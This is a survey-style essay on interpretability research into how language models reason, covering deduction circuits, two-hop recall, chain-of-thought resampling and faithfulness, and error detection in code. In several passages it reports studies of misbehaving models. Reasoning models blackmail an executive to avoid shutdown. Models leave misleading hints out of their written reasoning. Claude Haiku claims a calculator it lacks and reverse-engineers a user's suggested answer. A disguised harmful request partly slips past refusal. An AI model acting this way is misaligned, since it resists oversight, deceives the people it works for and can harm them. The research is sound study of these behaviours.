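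They also sorted attention heads into three groups: those that mark the boundaries between parts, those that gather information within a part, and those that fetch truth values. In Qwen3-14B, removing the leading heads of all three groups cut accuracy from 94.8% to 53.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing random heads from outside the groups did not lower accuracy. The division was less clear in the other two families. Llama started at only 60% accuracy and fell to 55% after the researchers removed a few heads from any group, while Mistral did badly even when they removed random heads.

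The analysis covers only pairs in which a model answered both versions correctly. With the facts first, the Qwen models did this on about 75% of pairs, but Llama and Mistral did so on 35 to 40%. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, so many of the pairs included for Llama and Mistral could be lucky guesses.

Chen, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they know when the MLPs matter but not what these layers compute. The step from "¬A or ¬B" to True is therefore still unexplained. Two variables have only four combinations of truth values, so a model that had memorised all four answers could produce the same results as one that evaluates "not" and "or".

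### Deductions with up to 18 facts and rules

In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) used longer problems and let the model write out its deduction. Each problem had 8 to 18 facts and rules about random letters, and the prompt included several solved examples. At each step, the model wrote down the known facts it was using, the rule it applied, and the conclusion. They tested five models, from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-30B-A3B. The problems were hard for these models. Qwen3-8B got about 65% of the steps right, and Llama-3.1-8B about 50%.

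The models were least certain at three points in each step, namely when choosing a fact, when deciding whether to add another, and when choosing a rule. To study the choice of rule, Nguyen and colleagues moved rules around. If the model had used rule 4, they copied its content into an unused rule, say rule 7, and gave rule 4 a condition that nothing in the problem could satisfy. The right choice was now rule 7. They then patched attention heads from the original run into the altered one and measured how far the model's preference moved back to rule 4:

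$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

Here Δ is the model's score for "rule 4" minus its score for "rule 7". If Δ is 4 in the original run, −4 in the altered run and 3.2 after the patch, the sufficiency is 0.9.

For each decision, patching about 3% of the model's heads was enough to restore most of the preference. This restored nearly all of the preference for the choice of fact or rule, and 60 to 85% for the decision to stop adding facts. In Llama, one head accounted for more than 30% of the effect on the choice of rule. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers and their effects were more evenly distributed, so patching only those with the largest effects restored much less.

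Nguyen and colleagues also switched off the leading heads for all three decisions, again about 3% of the total. On their own problems, the share of correct steps fell almost to zero in every model. On two established tests of deduction, ProntoQA and ProofWriter, phi-4's scores dropped to 35% and 41%, close to chance. It still wrote its deductions in the correct format, but the steps no longer made sense. Switching off the same number of random heads did far less damage. Switching off the leading heads also lowered scores on the general-knowledge exam MMLU, though by less, so these heads are not used only for logic. Setting a head's output to zero can push a network into a state it never normally enters, which may account for some of the damage.

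This is better evidence of rule application than the truth-value experiments, because the model had to follow the content of a rule to its new number. But the results only locate the heads and don't explain how a head recognises that a rule's condition matches a known fact. The researchers also did not examine the MLPs. And the model writes down each conclusion, so it doesn't have to keep B in its activations until the next step.

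Neither study reports the transplant of "B is true". The models had probably not seen these exact problems before, since the letters are random. But the patterns were familiar, and in the second study the prompt demonstrated the procedure, so the problems have only the second degree of novelty.

### Whether a circuit carries over

Some models can fail at a problem when only its wording changes. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models addition and subtraction problems written in digits and in words. For each format, they found the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the answer, then measured how many of these neurons were also in the top 1% for digits.

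| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the neurons used for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 14.5% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 7.8% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 6.9% |

Models with more overlap also tended to do better in English (a correlation of 0.75). On individual problems, the method predicts failure better than success, because a model that barely used its digit neurons was almost certain to be wrong, but one that used them heavily could still fail. A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted correctness about as well in English and better in Spanish and Italian. De Varda and colleagues say they have not linked these neurons to an algorithm.

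Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied variants that a model handles well. They changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four simple tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. One task lists which object is in which box, then asks about one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's behaviour on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Similarly, a circuit found on bugs near the top of a program might not explain how the model handles bugs further down.

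When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box questions, they found a single circuit that scored well on both (0.92 and 0.70, where 1 matches the full model). Circuits found on either task alone scored 0.12 or lower on the other. The combined circuit consisted largely of parts from those two circuits, so a researcher who saw only its high scores could easily mistake two mechanisms for one.

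### Two known facts that do not combine

In both deduction studies, the prompt contained all the facts. Models have more trouble combining facts they learned during training. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why, using an eight-layer transformer they trained from scratch.

The researchers invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, each linking one entity to another through a relation. The model learned every fact individually, along with 273,600 two-hop questions that used only 95% of the facts. The researchers could then test whether the model would combine the remaining 5%, which it had never seen in a two-hop question.

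| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | perfect | 100% |
| Learned only by itself | Used in two-hop training | improves late in training | 97% |
| Used in two-hop training | Learned only by itself | near chance | 97% |
| Learned only by itself | Learned only by itself | near chance | 84% |

The standard model's failures all involve the second fact. Suppose Ada's teacher is Ben, Ben was born in Oslo, and the question is where Ada's teacher was born. The lower layers identify Ben, and the upper layers then have to retrieve Oslo. But when the model learned Ben's birthplace as a separate fact, the text named him, so the lower layers could look up Oslo and the upper layers only had to pass it on as the answer. When the model identifies Ben in the two-hop question, the computation has already passed the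 layers that store his birthplace.

Zhang and colleagues checked both halves of this explanation. They replaced the representation of Ben at layer 5 with one taken from a different fact that also leads to Ben. As training went on, the model gave the right answer after this swap more often, at about the same time as it learned to answer new two-hop questions, so the first hop was working. For single facts, a simple linear formula predicted the final layer's activations almost perfectly from those at layer 5, as one would expect if the upper layers only pass the answer on, but it did worse on two-hop questions.

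The most convincing evidence is that accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially when the researchers trained only the upper layers on the neglected facts, presented as activations instead of words. The looped model in the table instead runs its layers twice in one pass, so a fact stored in them is available for both hops.

Looping may not solve the problem in general. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used a stricter test in which the linking entity (Ben) never appears in any two-hop training example. Zhang and colleagues had held back facts, so most of their linking entities would still have appeared in other two-hop questions. On the stricter test, both a standard and a looped transformer got almost every question wrong. A new design that passes the linking entity to the second loop as if it were an input word was almost perfectly accurate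 when trained to predict only the answer. When it was trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, its accuracy rose and then declined.

Experiments in ordinary English support the same conclusion. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The model could learn to answer questions about single facts with 97% accuracy, but it scored near zero on two-hop questions, such as when a person's friend was born. They then tried nine ways of adding two-hop examples for some of the people. The best raised accuracy to 76% on new questions about those people, but none raised it above 2% for everybody else. Accuracy on three-hop questions also stayed at about 1 or 2%. They conclude that the model had learned associations about particular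 people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

It is less clear how far this applies to large models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports training runs with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Almost every model could state a person's birth year, but only the largest transformers reached about 50% on the simplest two-hop version of the task. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came first. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

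Newer models do much better with real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions without written steps, and GPT-6 Astra has since gone further, as Subramani's airport questions showed. These results are consistent with the small-model experiments, because real people and places appear in many contexts and a large model may have seen most of them in some combination. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to limit this problem by dropping questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. That removes direct associations between the two, but each fact may still have appeared in other combinations.

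In debugging, the code is in the prompt, and Karmim and colleagues cite work in which models don't fail this way when the facts are in the prompt. But a model also relies on what it has learned about the language and its libraries. It might know what one function returns for an empty list and how another function handles that value, and still fail to combine the two facts in a single pass.

### Sparser activations on harder problems

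If a model's activations look different on unfamiliar problems, researchers might be able to detect when it is out of its depth. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, measured how evenly activity is spread across the vector at the last layer and last token of the prompt. Their main measure is the share of the vector's total energy held by its largest *k*% of entries:

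$$S_k(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k\%} h_i^2}{\sum_{i} h_i^2}$$

For a vector with ten entries and *k* = 10, the largest entry holds a tenth of the energy if all the entries are equal. If one entry is 3 and the other nine are 1, the largest holds 9/18, or half, so the second vector is sparser.

Activations became sparser as problems became harder in four ways: more difficult mathematics, more wrong options in a multiple-choice question, context that contradicts what the model has learned, and longer texts. On MATH-500, which has five levels of difficulty, the correlation between difficulty and sparsity was above 0.89. The trend holds across whole datasets, but Jin and colleagues describe it as noisy for individual problems. It is also weaker and less consistent in the layers before the last ones.

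These tests measure difficulty, not novelty. A 64,000-token text is hard even if everything in it is familiar. To connect the two, Jin and colleagues trained small transformers on an invented network of facts and rules, and compared memorised facts, familiar combinations of rules and unfamiliar ones. In the largest model, after 2,500 training steps, the top 5% of entries held 29.6% of the energy for memorised facts, 29.8% for familiar combinations and 30.1% for unfamiliar ones. The order is as predicted, but the differences are tiny, and the smaller models showed no clear trend.

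Jin and colleagues suggest that during training, activity first concentrates in a few entries as the model learns useful features, then spreads out again for inputs it has mastered. For unfamiliar inputs, it stays concentrated. This might be right, but they did not test whether making activations denser or sparser changes the answers. The measure also does not show which method the model is using, and it could partly reflect the model's uncertainty about its answer, because the last layer directly determines the scores for the next token.

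### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In July 2026, Quanta Magazine asked researchers whether correct answers show that a model reasons, in an article titled *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Much of the argument goes back to a 2025 paper by Apple researchers, *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the Apple results were wrong and came from a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have. The magazine also describes a Santa Fe Institute study by Melanie Mitchell and others, in which models did well on visual puzzles designed to test abstract reasoning but often used surface-level shortcuts.

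None of the people interviewed denies that the models get impressive results. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the sceptics, praised an OpenAI model's solution of a well-known open problem in geometry. He hypothesises that models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning, in which they combine examples from their training into a plausible solution. He thinks they mostly don't learn the underlying algorithm. Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to discount it because of how they do it.

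Part of this dispute is about whether it matters how a model reaches a right answer. If a proof passes a computer check, it is correct however the model found it. Mitchell compares this to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is useful although nobody knows which statistical associations it relies on. But she also wants models to reach right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust them where no such check exists. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google sets aside the word "reasoning" and asks whether a system can apply an algorithm reliably.

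Behavioural tests can answer much of Linzen's question. A model that solves small versions of a puzzle but fails on larger ones isn't reliably applying a general algorithm. A proof that no one had written before can't have been copied whole from the training data. Neither result identifies the model's method, because many procedures can produce the same answers on any finite set of problems. A few more right or wrong answers also can't refute "approximate retrieval", because the term is too loosely defined. Its defenders would need to specify what a model retrieves and what should happen when researchers change the retrieved material.

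Internal evidence is most useful where two explanations predict the same answers. A failed two-hop question looks the same from the outside whether the model never found Ben or found him but couldn't use him. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish these two failures, and their diagnosis led to a design change that worked on their test. Internal evidence can also signal a failure before anyone has a correct answer to compare with, as de Varda and colleagues showed for sums written in words and Huang and colleagues showed for price comparisons in an unfamiliar currency.

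Most of this evidence comes from models very different from the ones Bubeck and Kambhampati are arguing about. The two deduction studies used open models with at most about 30 billion parameters, which often failed at problems that current leading models would probably solve easily. Anthropic swapped hidden steps in Claude, which is closer to the models under debate, but the two-hop questions relied on everyday facts. A decisive experiment would give a leading model deductions over invented facts and transplant its internal representation of "B is true" from one deduction to another.

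## What written reasoning reveals and leaves out

Most of the experiments so far examine a single forward pass, but a reasoning model may run thousands of passes before it proposes a change to a program. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a model whose average attempt at a hard mathematics problem was 144 sentences long, or about 4,200 tokens. Covering one such attempt would take about 4,200 attribution graphs, one for each token, and none of them would explain why the model tried one approach and then dropped it. The written reasoning seems easier to study because anyone can read it.

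### Why a long chain is a different problem

In slides on their paper *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) list five things that make reasoning models hard to interpret. One is that the computation is serial, because each token becomes input to later passes. Another is that it is random, because software usually draws each token from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different chain of reasoning and answer.

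The computation is also discrete and not differentiable, because software reduces a long vector to one token at the end of each pass. The J-lens and attribution graphs both depend on measuring how much an output changes after a small change to an activation. For a given random draw, a small change either leaves the chosen token unchanged or replaces it with another, so there is no gradual effect to measure across that step.

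The last difficulty is choosing which unit of text to study. A single token is too small to mean much, and a paragraph may mix several steps. Bogdan and Macar chose sentences, which often express one proposition and are 10 to 30 times fewer than tokens.

### Part of the mechanism, or only a report

Two separate questions matter here. One is whether the answer depends on the text, and the other is whether the text matches what happened inside the network. A model working on the second-largest function could fall into any of four cases:

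| | Text matches the internal computation | Text does not match it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer depends on the text | The model writes "`second` is still 0" and uses that 0 in the next step | The model guesses a value, presents it as a calculation, and builds on it |
| Answer does not depend on the text | The model has already simulated the loop and writes down the same steps | The model recognises a textbook bug and describes a simulation it never ran |

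Evidence from inside models suggests that the text they write can be part of their reasoning mechanism. Pan and colleagues describe "iteration heads", attention heads that carry a result forward from the model's own earlier text. In a counting task, such a head attends to "Step 4" while the model writes "Step 5".

A common way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to put an error into the reasoning and see whether the model follows it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took reasoning chains from problems that Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model, had answered correctly. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there.

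| Questions | Normal accuracy | Continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the easy mathematics problems, the model usually continued as if the altered step weren't there. The three rows are not quite comparable, because Jia and Mu changed numbers or operations in GSM8K chains but inserted false statements in the others. When they also inserted false statements into GSM8K chains, the model followed 6.5% of them. When they changed numbers in a harder arithmetic task, it followed 64.5% of the changes. Difficulty therefore seems to matter much more than the kind of error.

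Some of the wrong answers may have had other causes, since the model normally gets 42% of the questions wrong. In one group of BIG-Bench Hard cases that the original rule had counted as following the inserted error, human annotators judged that the model had ignored the error 40% of the time. Still, words from the inserted errors reappeared more often in continuations that ended in wrong answers, so at least part of the effect is real.

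### Measuring what one sentence does

Resampling tests a sentence without inserting anything by hand. For sentence *S*<sub>i</sub> in a finished chain, the procedure in *Thought Anchors* is:

1. Keep the text before *S*<sub>i</sub> and have the model write the rest 100 times. Each run begins with a replacement sentence, *T*<sub>i</sub>.
2. Keep the text up to and including *S*<sub>i</sub>, and again have the model write the rest 100 times.
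3. Discard the runs from step 1 in which *T*<sub>i</sub> means much the same as *S*<sub>i</sub>, according to a model that scores how similar two sentences are.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets of runs.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

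Here *A* is the final answer when the model continues from *S*<sub>i</sub>, *A′* is the final answer when it continues from a replacement, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from".

Suppose a model has to predict what the faulty function returns for [-5, -2, -9], and its chain contains the sentence "Both variables start at 0, so no negative number can replace them." These made-up results show how the calculation works:

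| Runs | Answer 0 (correct) | Answer -5 |
|---|---|---|
| With the original sentence | 90 | 10 |
| With a replacement that differs in meaning | 25 | 25 |
| With a replacement that means the same (discarded) | 45 | 5 |

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

If the researcher had kept the discarded runs, the replacements would have led to 70 correct answers out of 100, and the score would have fallen to 0.15. The sentence would have looked unimportant only because the model so often restated it in other words.

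This is a fair experiment because a standard transformer carries nothing from one token to the next except the text and activations computed from that text. Two runs with the same text so far are therefore in the same state and diverge only through the random choice of the next token. However, the score doesn't show whether a sentence helped or harmed. It would also be zero for every sentence in a problem that the model always solves, even if the model could not have solved it without writing.

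### Thought anchors

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized reasoning model. From 1,000 problems in the MATH collection, they chose ten that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to sort the sentences into eight categories by function: restating the problem, planning, recalling facts, calculating, expressing doubt, combining results, checking earlier work or giving the answer.

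Calculations made up about a third of the sentences, more than any other category. They also looked the most important under an older method, which interrupts the chain after each sentence and forces the model to answer at once. Under resampling, however, plans (15.5% of sentences) and expressions of uncertainty (14%), which include backtracking, changed the final answer more than calculations or recalled facts did. For example, once the chain contains a plan to convert a number to decimal, the calculations that follow are largely predetermined, so they have little effect of their own on the answer. Bogdan and colleagues call the influential sentences "thought anchors".

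In their main example, a model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with a plausible shortcut, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The model's chances of success fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, which proposed converting the number to decimal first. The forced-answer method did not detect this turning point because the model had not yet done the calculation that sentence 13 led to.

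To connect the sentences with the network, the researchers looked for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These "receiver heads" attended most to plans, uncertainty and self-checks, and removing them reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. In a third method, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. In the base-16 problem, this method linked the decision to recheck the answer 20 (sentence 12) to the discovery that it conflicted with 19 (sentence 43), and both to the explanation about leading zeros (sentences 65 and 66).

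Bogdan and colleagues call this pattern a "tentative CoT circuit". It describes dependencies between sentences but does not explain how the network compares 20 with 19. The dependencies are uncertain because the blocking and resampling methods agreed only weakly (an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together). Blocking attention also puts the network in an unnatural state, and a sentence's position in the chain affects the receiver-head results.

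### Removing a sentence that keeps coming back

A model that loses a sentence at one point can write the same thing three sentences later. The measure in *Thought Anchors* checks only the immediate replacement, so it can underrate an idea that the model keeps returning to. Macar and colleagues corrected this in *Thought Branches*. They resample the chain, look for the closest match to the original sentence anywhere in the new text, and if they find one, resample again from there. The number of rounds before the idea disappears is the sentence's resilience. They then calculate importance only from runs in which the idea never returns:

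$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

The correction changed the results in a scenario from earlier Anthropic research. In the scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant reads that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In the chains that ended in blackmail, four reasoning models wrote sentences that appear to state a motive, such as "My primary goal is survival." All kinds of sentence seemed about equally important on the original measure. On the corrected measure, sentences about survival had almost no effect (0.001 to 0.003) and disappeared after one to four rounds, while sentences that set out a plan had more influence.

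Macar and colleagues present this as a failure to find an effect. Something resembling self-preservation could still influence the models on every run without appearing in any sentence. But the result means that a stated reason can look decisive and have little effect on what the model does. A debugging chain could contain similar sentences, such as "let me trace through this carefully".

### Sentences the model would not have written

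*Thought Branches* also tested inserting sentences by hand. The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by adding a doubt, an ethical concern or another option to the chain. They wrote the sentence themselves, took it from another model or from elsewhere in the same model's output, or had the model resample at that point until it produced a sentence with the right meaning. Only the resampled sentences changed the final decision much, with some reducing the blackmail rate by as much as 100%. Sentences from the other three sources had effects close to zero.

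The effects on the text immediately after the insertion were less one-sided, and in mathematics problems they partly reversed:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
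| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context than a strategic one. Code might resemble mathematics in this, but neither paper tested it. Macar and colleagues' results also make it harder to interpret the findings of Jia and Mu, who inserted errors that no model would write spontaneously. When Gemma ignored such an error in an easy problem, it may have done so because the text didn't fit, and it might still have depended on a step it had written itself.

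### A calculation worked backwards

Resampling can show that text affects an answer, but researchers have to look inside the network to learn whether the text accurately describes the computation. Lindsey and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. As described earlier, the model wrote that it had carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59. It wrote this explanation after giving its answer, so the explanation could not have affected the sum.

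The researchers also studied explanations that Haiku wrote before answering. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, the attribution graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as it had written. The cosine of 23,423 was too hard for it, and in one explanation it wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers think Haiku was guessing, though they can't rule out a computation that their method missed.

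In another version, Haiku had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division made 0.8 less likely, and when the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's written reasoning changed to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, a false suggestion did not change the result.

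The next step multiplies the written 0.8 by 5, so the 0.8 is part of the mechanism, but the written reasoning is wrong about where it came from. The graph did not explain why Haiku used the suggestion, because attribution graphs take attention patterns as given. Haiku was also not a reasoning model, and Ameisen, one of the paper's authors, said in O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability* that his team had not studied in depth how reasoning models differ.

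### How often models leave things out

Researchers can test for omissions on a larger scale by adding a misleading hint to multiple-choice questions, picking out the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and checking whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning for No Reason* summarises an experiment of this kind by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that followed hints often didn't mention them. According to Jia and Mu, the models in that work acknowledged the hint in less than 20% of cases.

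Newer results vary widely. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases, drawn from 12 open reasoning models, in which the model gave the hinted answer. The chain of thought and the answer shown to the user diverged on the hint in 55.4% of these cases. The rate was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. A chain can therefore be more informative than the explanation that accompanies the answer, so the two need separate tests.

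Some of the variation comes from how faithfulness is measured. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two automated judges classed 69.7% and 82.6% of the same chains as faithful. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the judges differed by 43 percentage points. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the type of hint and the method of judging.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between whether an answer was correct and whether it was faithful to the reasoning before it. Answers tended to be less faithful when the model was less certain of them, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 depending on the model and dataset.

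A hint that the written reasoning never mentions can still affect what that reasoning says. Macar and colleagues found 40 questions on which a hint about a professor's supposed opinion made a reasoning model more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor, copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and resampled the rest 100 times. This method is like activation patching, but with text in place of activations.

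As Macar and colleagues transplanted more of the chain, the model without the hint gave the wrong answer more often. The rise was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused it. Hints also made the word "Wait" 30% less common, which suggests that the model was less likely to question its own steps. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the chain is a real but biased process, rather than a justification made up for a decision the model has already made.

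They found something similar when Qwen3-8B assessed job applicants whose résumés differed only in the name and email address. Its written reasoning almost never mentioned race or sex as a reason, but the points it raised accounted on average for 77.5% of the difference between its decisions about Black women and white men. A statistical test supported this for only five of the eight résumés.

Other evidence fits the idea that models choose an answer before writing out their reasoning. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained linear probes on activations from before the chain begins, and concluded that models trained to follow instructions have often settled on an answer by then. Both accounts may be right for different questions, since a model could easily favour one of four options before writing anything but could hardly settle on a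 thousand-line patch.

### What happens before "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "wait" when they are about to reconsider. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) investigated what leads DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to do this. The researchers trained a crosscoder on this model and its base model. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns features across two models at once. A small set of features, active just before the word, made "wait" more or less likely. Changing some of them led the model to restart, recall something it knew, express uncertainty or double-check. These features are therefore a cause of backtracking, but the experiment doesn't explain what activates them, and a model can write "wait" without having found a mistake.

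*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used probes on the activations of nine models to look for signs of mistakes while the models wrote their chains of thought. The probes detected faulty reasoning better than a method that used only the text, scoring 0.20 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 65% of the wrong chains, the text sounded confident although the probe's error score was high.

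Four attempts to use this signal to correct the reasoning failed, and the paper concludes that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". That goes further than the evidence. In one attempt, the researchers patched activations from correct chains into wrong ones, and the model's output became incoherent. Such a damaging edit can't show whether the model normally uses the signal. Jia and Mu's probes could similarly predict whether Gemma would follow an inserted error, but pushing activations along a single probe direction didn't change what it did. Combining eight directions changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where it had followed the error.

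*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) has better causal evidence, from a simpler task. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and then judged whether its answers were right. Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was 1.17 on a scale where 0 means none, and it fell to 0.09 when the researchers corrupted the answer in the checking prompt. Restoring only the activation at one position just after the answer brought error detection back. Removing the information at that position alone had no effect, but removing it from the last token of the answer severely impaired error detection when done at layers up to the middle of the model. The model seems to form its assessment at the end of the answer and copy it to the next position, which serves as a backup.

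Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same arrangement. Researchers have found a signal that affects error detection and know roughly where it travels, but they don't know how the network compares an answer with what it has learned. Checking a recalled fact may also have little in common with checking a derivation or a loop in code.

Lindsey and colleagues came closer to explaining a change of course in a case where Haiku began to answer a disguised request for dangerous instructions, then stopped after one sentence and wrote "However". Features for harmful requests combined with features for the start of a new sentence to produce that word. They predicted that Haiku would take longer to refuse if it couldn't start a new sentence, and asking it not to use punctuation did make the disguised request somewhat more effective. But when they switched off the new-sentence features and let attention change in response,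 Haiku kept complying. They concluded that the key part of the mechanism depends on attention, which the graph doesn't explain.

A model can backtrack without writing "wait" or any other text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through a series of internal steps without writing text between them. In 32% of cases, a model favoured one option for at least three steps and then settled on another. In 72% of those cases, the option it dropped was the wrong answer most similar in meaning to the question. Accuracy was 34% higher when the model switched options, but this comparison can't establish that switching caused the difference.

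### Is the text enough for hard tasks?

One argument for reading a model's written reasoning is that models can leave things out on easy questions but not on hard ones. A long enough computation has to go through the text, so a reader should be able to find its intermediate results there. Macar and colleagues draw on a version of this argument by Scott Emmons and others.

The first half of this argument is well supported. A single pass has proven limits, and written steps protected Claude from damage to its J-space. Jia and Mu's results also support it, since Gemma followed its text more closely on harder questions. The hint experiments are weaker counterevidence than they first appear. Copying a professor's answer takes very little computation, so a model can do it without writing it down. Its failure to mention a hint is therefore little evidence that it could hide a fifty-step simulation.

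The argument does less to show that a reader can recover the results, because text can carry information forward without meaning what it appears to mean. Quanta Magazine reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct chains with incorrect or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. It also cites work finding that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends that researchers keep using chains of thought to communicate, but check them against the model's internals before treating them as explanations.

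The level of difficulty at which models need to write out their reasoning is also rising. GPT-6 Astra can do so much without writing anything that many ordinary bugs may fall below that level. Outsiders can't read the leading models' original chains of thought either. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI has withheld them since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. A summary rewritten by another model can't be resampled, and it may omit the hesitations and changes of plan that matter most.

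When researchers have the full text of a long chain of reasoning, they can use resampling to test which intermediate results and decisions the answer depended on. The text can't show how the model arrived at each of them. In the base-16 problem, resampling identified sentence 13 as the turning point, but the forward passes that produced it remain unexplained. Similarly, if the pivotal sentence in a debugging chain were "the problem must be the starting values", the model would have located the fault in the forward passes that led up to that sentence, and the text wouldn't show how.

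## How a model recognises faulty code

When a user asks a model to check a program, the model has to register that something is wrong before it can look for the cause. If it does this within a forward pass, its activations should differ between faulty and correct code. Researchers have found several such differences and often describe them as representations of correctness. But a signal that rises on faulty code could mean at least four things:

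- Unusual text: the code contains something that rarely appears in that context, such as an odd variable name.
- Broken syntax: the code violates the rules of the programming language.
- Familiar bug: the code resembles mistakes that were common in the model's training data.
- Computed mismatch: the model has worked out something about what the code does, and this conflicts with what the task requires.

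The function for finding the second-largest number contains no unusual text or broken syntax, but a model could recognise its textbook bug from memory. Starting at 0 is a mistake only for some tasks, though. If the list contains the heights of two or more people, the same nine lines always return the right answer. A model that reacts to the familiar pattern would wrongly report a bug there, and it would miss faults that no textbook mentions. To catch this kind of fault in general, a model would have to compute a mismatch between what the code does and what the task requires.

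Small changes to the function and its task could separate the four meanings. This table shows which signals should appear in each case:

| Starting values | Task | Unusual text | Broken syntax | Familiar bug | Computed mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Second largest of any numbers | no | no | yes | yes |
| 0 | Second largest of people's heights | no | no | yes | no |
| Minus infinity, with odd names and spacing | Second largest of any numbers | yes | no | no | no |
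| Minus infinity, with a colon missing | Second largest of any numbers | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Minus infinity | Second smallest of any numbers | no | no | no | yes |

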